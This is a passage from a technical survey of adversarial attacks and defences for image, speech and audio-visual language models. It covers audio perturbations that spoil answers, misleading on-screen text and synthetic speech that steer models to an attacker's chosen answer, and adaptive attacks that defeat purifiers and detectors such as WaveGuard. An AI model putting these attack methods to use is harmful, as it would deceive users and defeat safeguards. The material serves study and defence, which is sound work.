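| ImageBind | 73.1% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 57.1% | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| LanguageBind | 75.4% | 7.0% | 1.6% | 94.7% | 10.9% | 4.1% |

Under attack, all three encoders labelled sounds slightly more accurately than pictures, although the paper's abstract calls sound "especially vulnerable". This small advantage may come from the task, because guessing is right 2% of the time with 50 kinds of sound and 0.1% of the time with 1,000 kinds of picture. The choice of encoder could matter far more than whether the input is sound or pictures. On two sets of videos, UniBind was still 17% and 20% accurate at the lower limit, while LanguageBind fell below 1% on both.

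These results concern barking dogs and similar noises, not speech, and equal limits on changes to images and sounds do not make those changes equally noticeable. The results also leave out the language model's share of the effect, the factor g. Measuring g would require applying matched small perturbations to the image and audio inputs of one complete model, and no published study seems to have done this. *RLBind* (2025) notes that thorough robustness tests on inputs such as audio "remain scarce" even for encoders.

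### Changing only the sound

Hussain and colleagues attacked complete models, but only through their audio input. They computed a single ten-second sound and added it to the soundtrack of every video, repeating it where necessary and leaving the pictures and the question unchanged. They counted an attack as successful when a correct answer became wrong. Their main test was AVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. Many of the questions require both sight and hearing.

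They tried six objectives, separately and together. The table gives results for VideoLLaMA2. The last column is a signal-to-noise ratio that ignores overall volume.

| What the added sound was designed to do | Correct answers spoiled | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All six objectives together | 96.0% | −6.2 dB |
| Change the sound encoder's output | 89.1% | −1.8 dB |
| Make the language model attend more to sound | 56.2% | 0.3 dB |
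| Make it attend less to the pictures | 18.7% | −1.0 dB |
| Make its attention patterns random | 17.2% | 0.1 dB |
| Change its internal vectors | 15.1% | 0.6 dB |
| Make the right answer less probable | 10.3% | −11.5 dB |

Most of these perturbations were roughly as strong as the original sound, and the most successful one had about twice its amplitude. Hussain and colleagues call some of the distortions small, based partly on applying a similarity score developed for pictures to spectrograms. On a waveform running from −1 to 1, they set limits of between 0.3 and 1.0 on how much each sample could change. Even the lowest limit is 15 times the one used for the short sound that silenced Whisper.

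The loudest sound spoiled the fewest answers, and two sounds less than a decibel apart spoiled 89.1% and 18.7%, so loudness alone does not explain the damage. The encoder seems to be the weak point, but the early layers of the language model also matter. Drawing attention to the sound in only the first ten layers spoiled 40% of answers, compared with 2% for the last ten. The ranking in the table also depends on how long each attack ran. With more recordings and more steps, the success rate of the attack on the right answer's probability rose from 10.3% to 93.2%.

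The added sound that spoiled 96% of answers on AVQA spoiled only 13.8% on questions about musical performances. Sounds made for one model spoiled between 1% and 5% of another model's answers. But this test used a weak version of the attack, which had spoiled only 4–10% of answers on the models it was made for, so it is unclear whether a strong attack would transfer. For example, the sound designed for Qwen3-Omni spoiled 4.4% of that model's answers and 3.8% of Qwen2.5-Omni's.

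A comparison of encoders gives better evidence that transfer is limited. The attack on VideoLLaMA2's sound encoder lowered the similarity between the vectors for the original and altered sound to 0.50, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The same attack left the similarity at 0.62 or above in three other encoders. Hussain and colleagues did not attack the pictures in the same way, so their results show that these models can be attacked through sound, but not whether that is easier than attacking them through pictures.

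### Misleading words, written and spoken

An attacker can also send the same message through different inputs. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) chose a wrong answer to each question about a video, then put it in the text prompt, wrote it on the screen or had a synthetic voice say it. The voice repeated its sentence throughout the clip at twice the normal volume.

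Viewers can read or hear these words, as they could read the "iPod" label on the apple that misled CLIP, so the words are not small perturbations. The model may perceive them correctly, but it mistakenly follows them instead of the rest of the video.

The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer the attacker chose. MMA-Bench has separate questions about what a video shows and what can be heard in it, with 49 possible labels. WorldSense has multiple-choice questions about both, so some answers match the attacker's choice by chance.

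| Model and questions | No attack | Text prompt | Writing on screen | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MMA-Bench visual | 0.0% | 58.7% | 50.3% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MMA-Bench audio | 0.5% | 72.3% | 46.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, WorldSense | 17.7% | 76.9% | 73.2% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, MMA-Bench visual | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, MMA-Bench audio | 0.0% | 3.4% | 12.2% | 6.7% |
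| Gemini 3.7 Flash, WorldSense | 9.5% | 53.8% | 56.7% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, MMA-Bench visual | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, MMA-Bench audio | 0.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, WorldSense | 10.0% | 46.6% | 41.0% | 32.2% |

The strongest of the three channels varied with the model, the dataset and the type of question. But writing on the screen misled the models more than speech did in every row, and also in all three tests of a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even when the question was about sound. This is some evidence that models are more easily misled by words they see than by words they hear, although nobody matched the writing and the speech for how noticeable they were.

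The words also affected answers to questions about the other sense. Speech alone lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on visual questions from 76.7% to 63.8%, with every frame unchanged. When speech and writing named the same wrong answer, the model gave that answer to 83.1% of visual questions. When they named different wrong answers, it gave the written one 57.6% of the time and the spoken one 20.5%. When they conflicted on questions about sound, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the spoken answer slightly more often than the written one, 5.5% against 3.7%.

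The content of the added speech mattered much more than the presence of extra sound. On WorldSense, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 16–17% of the time when the added sound was random noise or unrelated speech, about the same as without an attack. A voice saying "The answer is B" raised the rate to 23.2%, and a voice reading out the full text of the wrong answer raised it to 64.0%. Misleading speech hardly affected PandaGPT, an older model, probably because it processes speech poorly.

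Chen and Ghadiyaram also turned the voice down and asked 16 people what they noticed.

| Volume of the added speech | Listeners noticed it | Listeners understood every word | Qwen2.5-Omni gave the chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | not applicable | not applicable | 18.3% |
| 5% of normal | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 25% of normal | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 200% of normal | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

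Speech that most listeners missed had only a small effect on the model. At 25% volume, the model was influenced by words that people usually heard but rarely understood in full.

### Errors without an attacker

Accuracy on unaltered inputs doesn't show whether a model's vision or hearing is weaker, because differences in scores partly reflect how hard the questions are. On unaltered videos from MMA-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 96.8% of visual questions correctly but only 62.7% of questions about sound. For the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the figures were 97.3% and 95.0%. In a test about musical performances, Qwen2.5-Omni did better on sound than on pictures, scoring 81.0% against 66.9%.

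Many of the errors that the strongest current models still make on easy questions involve sight. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four related versions of a question correctly on every repeated try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

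Those errors occurred without any attack, and the exam started from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Its questions contain text and sometimes a picture, but no sound. The 73% therefore shows that leading models still see less reliably than they handle text, but it doesn't measure how well they hear.

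## Which defences work, and do they work for both?

Adversarial training has held up better than any other practical defence. It makes image classifiers much harder to fool and has helped speech recognisers too, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and still lets many attacks through. Most other defences looked strong until somebody who knew how they worked attacked them. Some defences rely on the structure of speech, and their designers have argued that this makes them harder to beat than similar defences for images, but the evidence for that is mixed.

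### Training on attacks

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done their worst to each example:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], provided that no entry of δ is larger than ε,

where E is the average over the training examples. The program works on the two parts in turn. It attacks a batch of training pictures, usually with about ten steps of projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered pictures correctly. If the attack has pushed a picture of a snail towards "mitten", the network trains on the altered picture with the label "snail". The program has to compute new perturbations for every batch, because the old ones stop working as the weights change.

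This makes training take much more computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times as much for building a robust network as for an ordinary one.

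Training on attacks made with a single gradient step takes less computation, but the training can collapse. The network then resists single-step attacks, but multi-step attacks still fool it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed about half the time. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network classified 50.45% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. In the paper's comparison, only a multi-step method that took several times as much computation did better.

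Robust networks also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. At the usual per-pixel limits, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, because every robust network there was compared with an ordinary one of the same design. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the comparisons used a similar design.

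### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, and one uses only the classifier's outputs. The table shows accuracy with and without these attacks.

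| Classifier | Pictures and limit per pixel value | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best ImageNet entry in VanillaBench | ImageNet, 4 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, 4 levels | 83.9% | 71.0% |

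The best CIFAR-10 network is only about a point less accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinary one in the table, but it is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional artificial pictures. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. They reduced the computing needed by training mostly on shrunken pictures with two-step attacks and switching to full-size pictures and three-step attacks at the end. Training still took about 12 times as much computing as it did for the previous best ImageNet network, but the new network's robust accuracy was 11.4 points higher.

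To find out how far this can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a formula to the results. For training pictures of perfect quality, it reads:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. More weights and more pictures shrink the first two terms, but E remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. The best network had used a little over 10²¹.

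In a small test, people also got only about 90% of the attacked pictures right. Bartoldson and colleagues found that roughly a tenth of the perturbations had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Such pictures are not strictly adversarial examples, so a perfect score would be the wrong goal. They do not account for the gap between the networks' 74% and people's 90%, which larger networks and training sets alone are unlikely to close on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, Wang and colleagues saw no sign of the gains from scale levelling off in their largest experiments.

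### Why a standard attack is not enough

A defence can make an attack fail without making the classifier robust. If the defence makes the gradient very small, noisy or misleading, projected gradient descent moves in the wrong direction, although harmful perturbations still exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. Detecting it requires an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

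"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, shows how large the difference can be. It gives a network several copies of a picture at different resolutions, each altered by noise and other random changes. It then takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a rule that prevents any one layer from dominating. The defence did well against AutoAttack without adversarial training. Perturbations that made it predict "cat" also looked somewhat like a cat, which many people take as a sign of robustness.

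Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the attack used in the original test could have found the weakness. They retrained the last layer so that every picture certainly had an adversarial example nearby, then ran that attack again. It found one only 60% of the time. They then improved the attack one step at a time on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, with a limit of 8 levels.

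| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, built on a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

None of these techniques was new. Averaging over random changes is known as expectation over transformation, and other researchers had already used it to get a printed turtle classified as a rifle. According to Zhang and colleagues, breaking a defence now mostly requires applying known methods thoroughly rather than finding new ideas.

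Attacks can be faulty too. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two creators, found that a bug in an earlier version of the same evaluation let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. The corrected attack still broke the defence.

RobustBench lists an adaptive result next to the AutoAttack score where one exists. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside a trained network, seemed to raise the best CIFAR-10 network's score from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack lowered that to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without MeanSparse. The leading ImageNet entry in the earlier table also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack, so it may be somewhat too high. Three published defences further down the list score below 0.3%.

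### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that no attack can overturn, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, engineers train a network on noisy pictures, and the finished system classifies many noisy copies of each new picture, perhaps 1,000, and combines the answers. In the usual version, it takes a vote. If the winning label has a probability of at least p under noise of strength σ, no perturbation shorter than

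R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome. R is called the certified radius. It limits the perturbation's total length, the square root of the sum of squares, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 990 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "snail". Allowing for sampling error, we can be 99.9% sure that the true probability is at least 97.6%. Φ⁻¹(0.976) is 1.98, so the certified radius is about 0.49. In a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, an attacker who changes every value equally would reach this radius at about 2.3 brightness levels each. In a 224-by-224 picture, a third of a level would be enough. The guarantee therefore covers far smaller changes of this kind than the 4 and 8 levels allowed in the leaderboard tests, though the smoothed classifier may in practice resist larger ones.

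Other methods prove robustness by calculating bounds through the network, but they greatly reduce accuracy. One network of this kind on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8 levels, but it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

A simple vote works poorly for speech because noisy copies of a recording often produce slightly different transcripts. If three copies come out as "open the door", "open a door" and "open the drawer", each transcript gets one vote. Speech engineers solve this by aligning the transcripts and voting on each word separately. "Open" wins by three votes to none, "the" and "door" each win by two to one, and the result is "open the door". The alignment also needs empty places because some transcripts contain words that others lack.

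This change weakens the guarantee. If each of ten words is correct in 90% of noisy copies, independently of the others, the whole sentence is correct in only 35% of them. The formula gives no positive radius for a probability below one half. Each word could have its own radius, 1.28σ at 90%, but an attacker who inserts a word can shift the alignment and change which words are compared with each other.

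Even that radius would be very small. In five seconds of sound, the noise has a total length of about 283σ, so a perturbation of length 1.28σ is 47 decibels weaker than the noise. If the noise is 20 decibels weaker than the speech, the guarantee would only cover perturbations at least 67 decibels weaker than the speech. Attackers who know a recogniser's weights can already succeed with perturbations 30 to 45 decibels weaker than the speech without making them obvious, so they don't need to stay within the guaranteed range. Noisy copies may still disrupt many attacks on speech, but adaptive attacks are needed to measure how many.

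### Cleaning the input with a generative model

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. Most recent versions use a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic pictures in many small steps. The defender adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The perturbation survives if there is too little noise, but too much may cause the model to replace the snail with something else.

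This defence is hard to test properly. DiffPure, the best-known version, runs dozens of denoising steps, and an attacker needs a lot of memory to carry the gradient back through all of them. *ADBM* (2024) reports that this made earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure too weak, and adds that purification is slow. *DiffAttack* (2023) uses less memory by processing the steps in segments. It also pushes the intermediate images away from where they should be, and did much more damage than previous adaptive attacks.

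DiffBreak, an attack from 2025, makes smooth changes across larger areas of the picture, which diffusion models are less likely to treat as noise. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard purifiers against it on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell to 0.0% for both. The paper's own purifier did much better in the same test. DiffBreak limits how different a picture looks instead of how much each pixel changes, so the 0.0% isn't directly comparable with the RobustBench scores. The result does show that a purifier can fail completely when the attacker makes changes that resemble normal picture content.

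The same method works on sound. A diffusion model trained on clean recordings can add noise to a waveform and then remove it before the recogniser transcribes it. An attacker who knows about the purifier can again include it in the gradient calculation. A speech purifier also has less room for error than an image purifier, because a small change in one sound can turn "can" into "can't", while a slight change to the shell in a picture of a snail still leaves a recognisable snail.

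### Checking whether a transcript is stable

Some defences for speech try to detect attacks instead of resisting them. The temporal-dependency check transcribes the first part of a recording alone and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. With ordinary speech, the two should nearly match. With an adversarial recording, the full transcript may start with "okay google browse" while the first part alone produces something different, because the attacker designed the perturbation to work only on the whole recording.

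*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes how other researchers defeated this defence. Their attack also required partial recordings of several lengths to produce the right transcript. It fooled the detector every time, with very little additional noise.

WaveGuard compares the transcript of a recording x with that of a transformed version g(x). It raises an alarm if

(letters inserted, deleted or replaced) / (length of the longer transcript) > t,

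where t is a threshold. In one example, DeepSpeech wrote "browse to evil dot com" for an adversarial recording. After WaveGuard turned the recording into a mel spectrogram and back into sound, the transcript was, apart from one missing letter, the sentence the person had actually said: "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about".

Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations. Three are simple: storing each sample with fewer bits, discarding samples and filling them in again, and filtering out very low and very high frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. One is the mel spectrogram. The other, linear predictive coding, describes each sample as

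x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + aₚx(n−p) + e(n),

where the numbers a describe the shape of the vocal tract and e is the sound that enters it. WaveGuard keeps the numbers a and replaces e with random noise, so only changes that affect the description of the vocal tract survive.

All five transformations worked against attackers who did not know about the defence. They separated ordinary recordings from targeted attacks with 95–100% accuracy, and from universal noise with 83–92% accuracy. Universal noise is harder to detect because it garbles the original words without replacing them with a completely different sentence.

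### Are adaptive attacks harder on speech?

Hussain and colleagues then attacked WaveGuard themselves. The adaptive attack looks for a perturbation that makes DeepSpeech write the target sentence t both before and after the transformation:

minimise CTC-loss(x + δ, t) + CTC-loss(g(x + δ), t), provided that no sample of δ exceeds a limit.

The table shows the results for 100 recordings. The loudness column compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording. A detection accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

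| Transformation | Loudness of perturbation | Target sentence after transformation | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −45.3 dB | not applicable | not applicable |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 72% | 50.0% |
| Fewer bits per sample | −36.7 dB | 81% | 50.0% |
| Fewer samples | −32.7 dB | 78% | 50.0% |
| Linear predictive coding | −29.4 dB | 0% | 86.0% |
| Mel spectrogram | −29.4 dB | 0% | 95.5% |
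| Linear predictive coding, higher limit | −16.7 dB | 73% | 50.0% |
| Mel spectrogram, higher limit | −15.1 dB | 31% | 50.0% |

Adaptive attacks had already broken similar defences for image classifiers. Hussain and colleagues attribute the better results for speech to its longer output. After the transformation, an altered picture only has to keep one wrong label, but an altered recording has to keep the attacker's intended symbol at every time step.

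Their own figures give this explanation only limited support. Every transformation in the table requires the attacker to control every time step, yet filtering required a perturbation only about one decibel louder, while the mel spectrogram required one about 30 decibels louder. What the transformation removes seems to matter much more than the length of the transcript. The temporal-dependency check also counts against the explanation, because attackers beat it with little extra noise even though they had to control several transcripts at once.

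The two strongest transformations may also have succeeded partly because the attack was weak. A simple approximation of the gradient failed against both, and a more accurate one worked better, so an even better one might succeed with quieter noise. At the lower limit, the attack on the mel-spectrogram defence produced the target sentence only 34% of the time even before the transformation, whereas much quieter noise produced it every time when there was no defence. The two goals may conflict, or the search may have got stuck, as searches for exact sentences often do in recurrent recognisers such as DeepSpeech. The adaptive test covered only DeepSpeech.

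A fairer test of the explanation would apply the same transformations to a model that outputs one keyword and to one that transcribes whole sentences. If output length matters, the attack on the keyword model should succeed with much quieter noise than the attack on the sentence model.

### Asking several recognisers

A defender can also give the same recording to several recognisers and raise an alarm if they disagree. This relies on attacks transferring poorly between speech models. It would probably have exposed the *GhostPrefix* attack on a Whisper-based assistant, because Zoom's transcript contained only the real question.

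The protection depends on how different the recognisers are. Attacks transfer much better between models with similar pretraining, and a private version of Whisper shares many weaknesses with the public one. An attacker who knows which recognisers the defender uses can also attack them all at once by optimising against the sum of their losses. The song-based attack by Fang and colleagues used four surrogate models and fooled four commercial services without querying them, so agreement among recognisers does not prove that a recording is harmless.

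Because attacks are rare, most of the alarms from any detector can also be false. If one command in 10,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine commands, users will see about 100 false alarms for every real attack. Hussain and colleagues therefore prefer the mel spectrogram to linear predictive coding, because it caught the most adaptive attacks when they set the threshold to produce almost no false alarms. A strict threshold is harder to set for detectors that compare several recognisers, because recognisers often disagree about unclear speech even without an attacker.

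### Adversarial training for speech

In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues argued that defences for voice systems have to differ substantially from those for images. Two of the differences they describe weaken the case for adversarial training. First, some attacks exploit the gap between what a fixed front end such as MFCC keeps and what people hear, so training on gradient-based perturbations may not prepare a recogniser for them. Second, recurrent networks make the attacks needed for training slower and less reliable to generate.

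Computing time was a serious obstacle with the attacks of the time. At three minutes per recording, roughly the speed of Carlini and Wagner's attack, a single training pass through 100,000 recordings would take about seven months on one graphics card. But adversarial training needs only a few gradient steps that make the correct transcript less likely, not perturbations that produce an exact sentence. These steps slow training by about the same factor as for images. Newer recognisers based on Transformers also avoid the recurrent calculation.

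In later experiments with *TransferBreaker*, standard adversarial training more than halved the word error rate under attack, but raised it by about four percentage points on ordinary speech. Transcripts of attacked speech still had about two errors for every five words, too many to be of much use.

Keyword recognition allows a rough comparison with image classification. Mousavi and colleagues trained a wav2vec 2.0 model to resist attacks, and it recognised 69.5% of keywords correctly under a standard gradient attack limited to 30 decibels, equivalent to about 4 levels per pixel value in an image. At that limit, the ImageNet classifier by Wang and colleagues labelled 71.0% of images correctly. The classifier's defence is probably better, because it had to choose among 1,000 labels and faced a stronger set of attacks. It also benefited from far more training data and several more years of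 research on adversarial training for images.

Robustness to one kind of change carries over only partly to others. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier against perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel. Its accuracy was 70.4% when the limit applied instead to the perturbation's Euclidean length, but only 46.7% when it applied to the sum of the absolute changes. The tests with handwritten digits also showed that networks trained to resist pixel changes can remain easy to fool with rotations.
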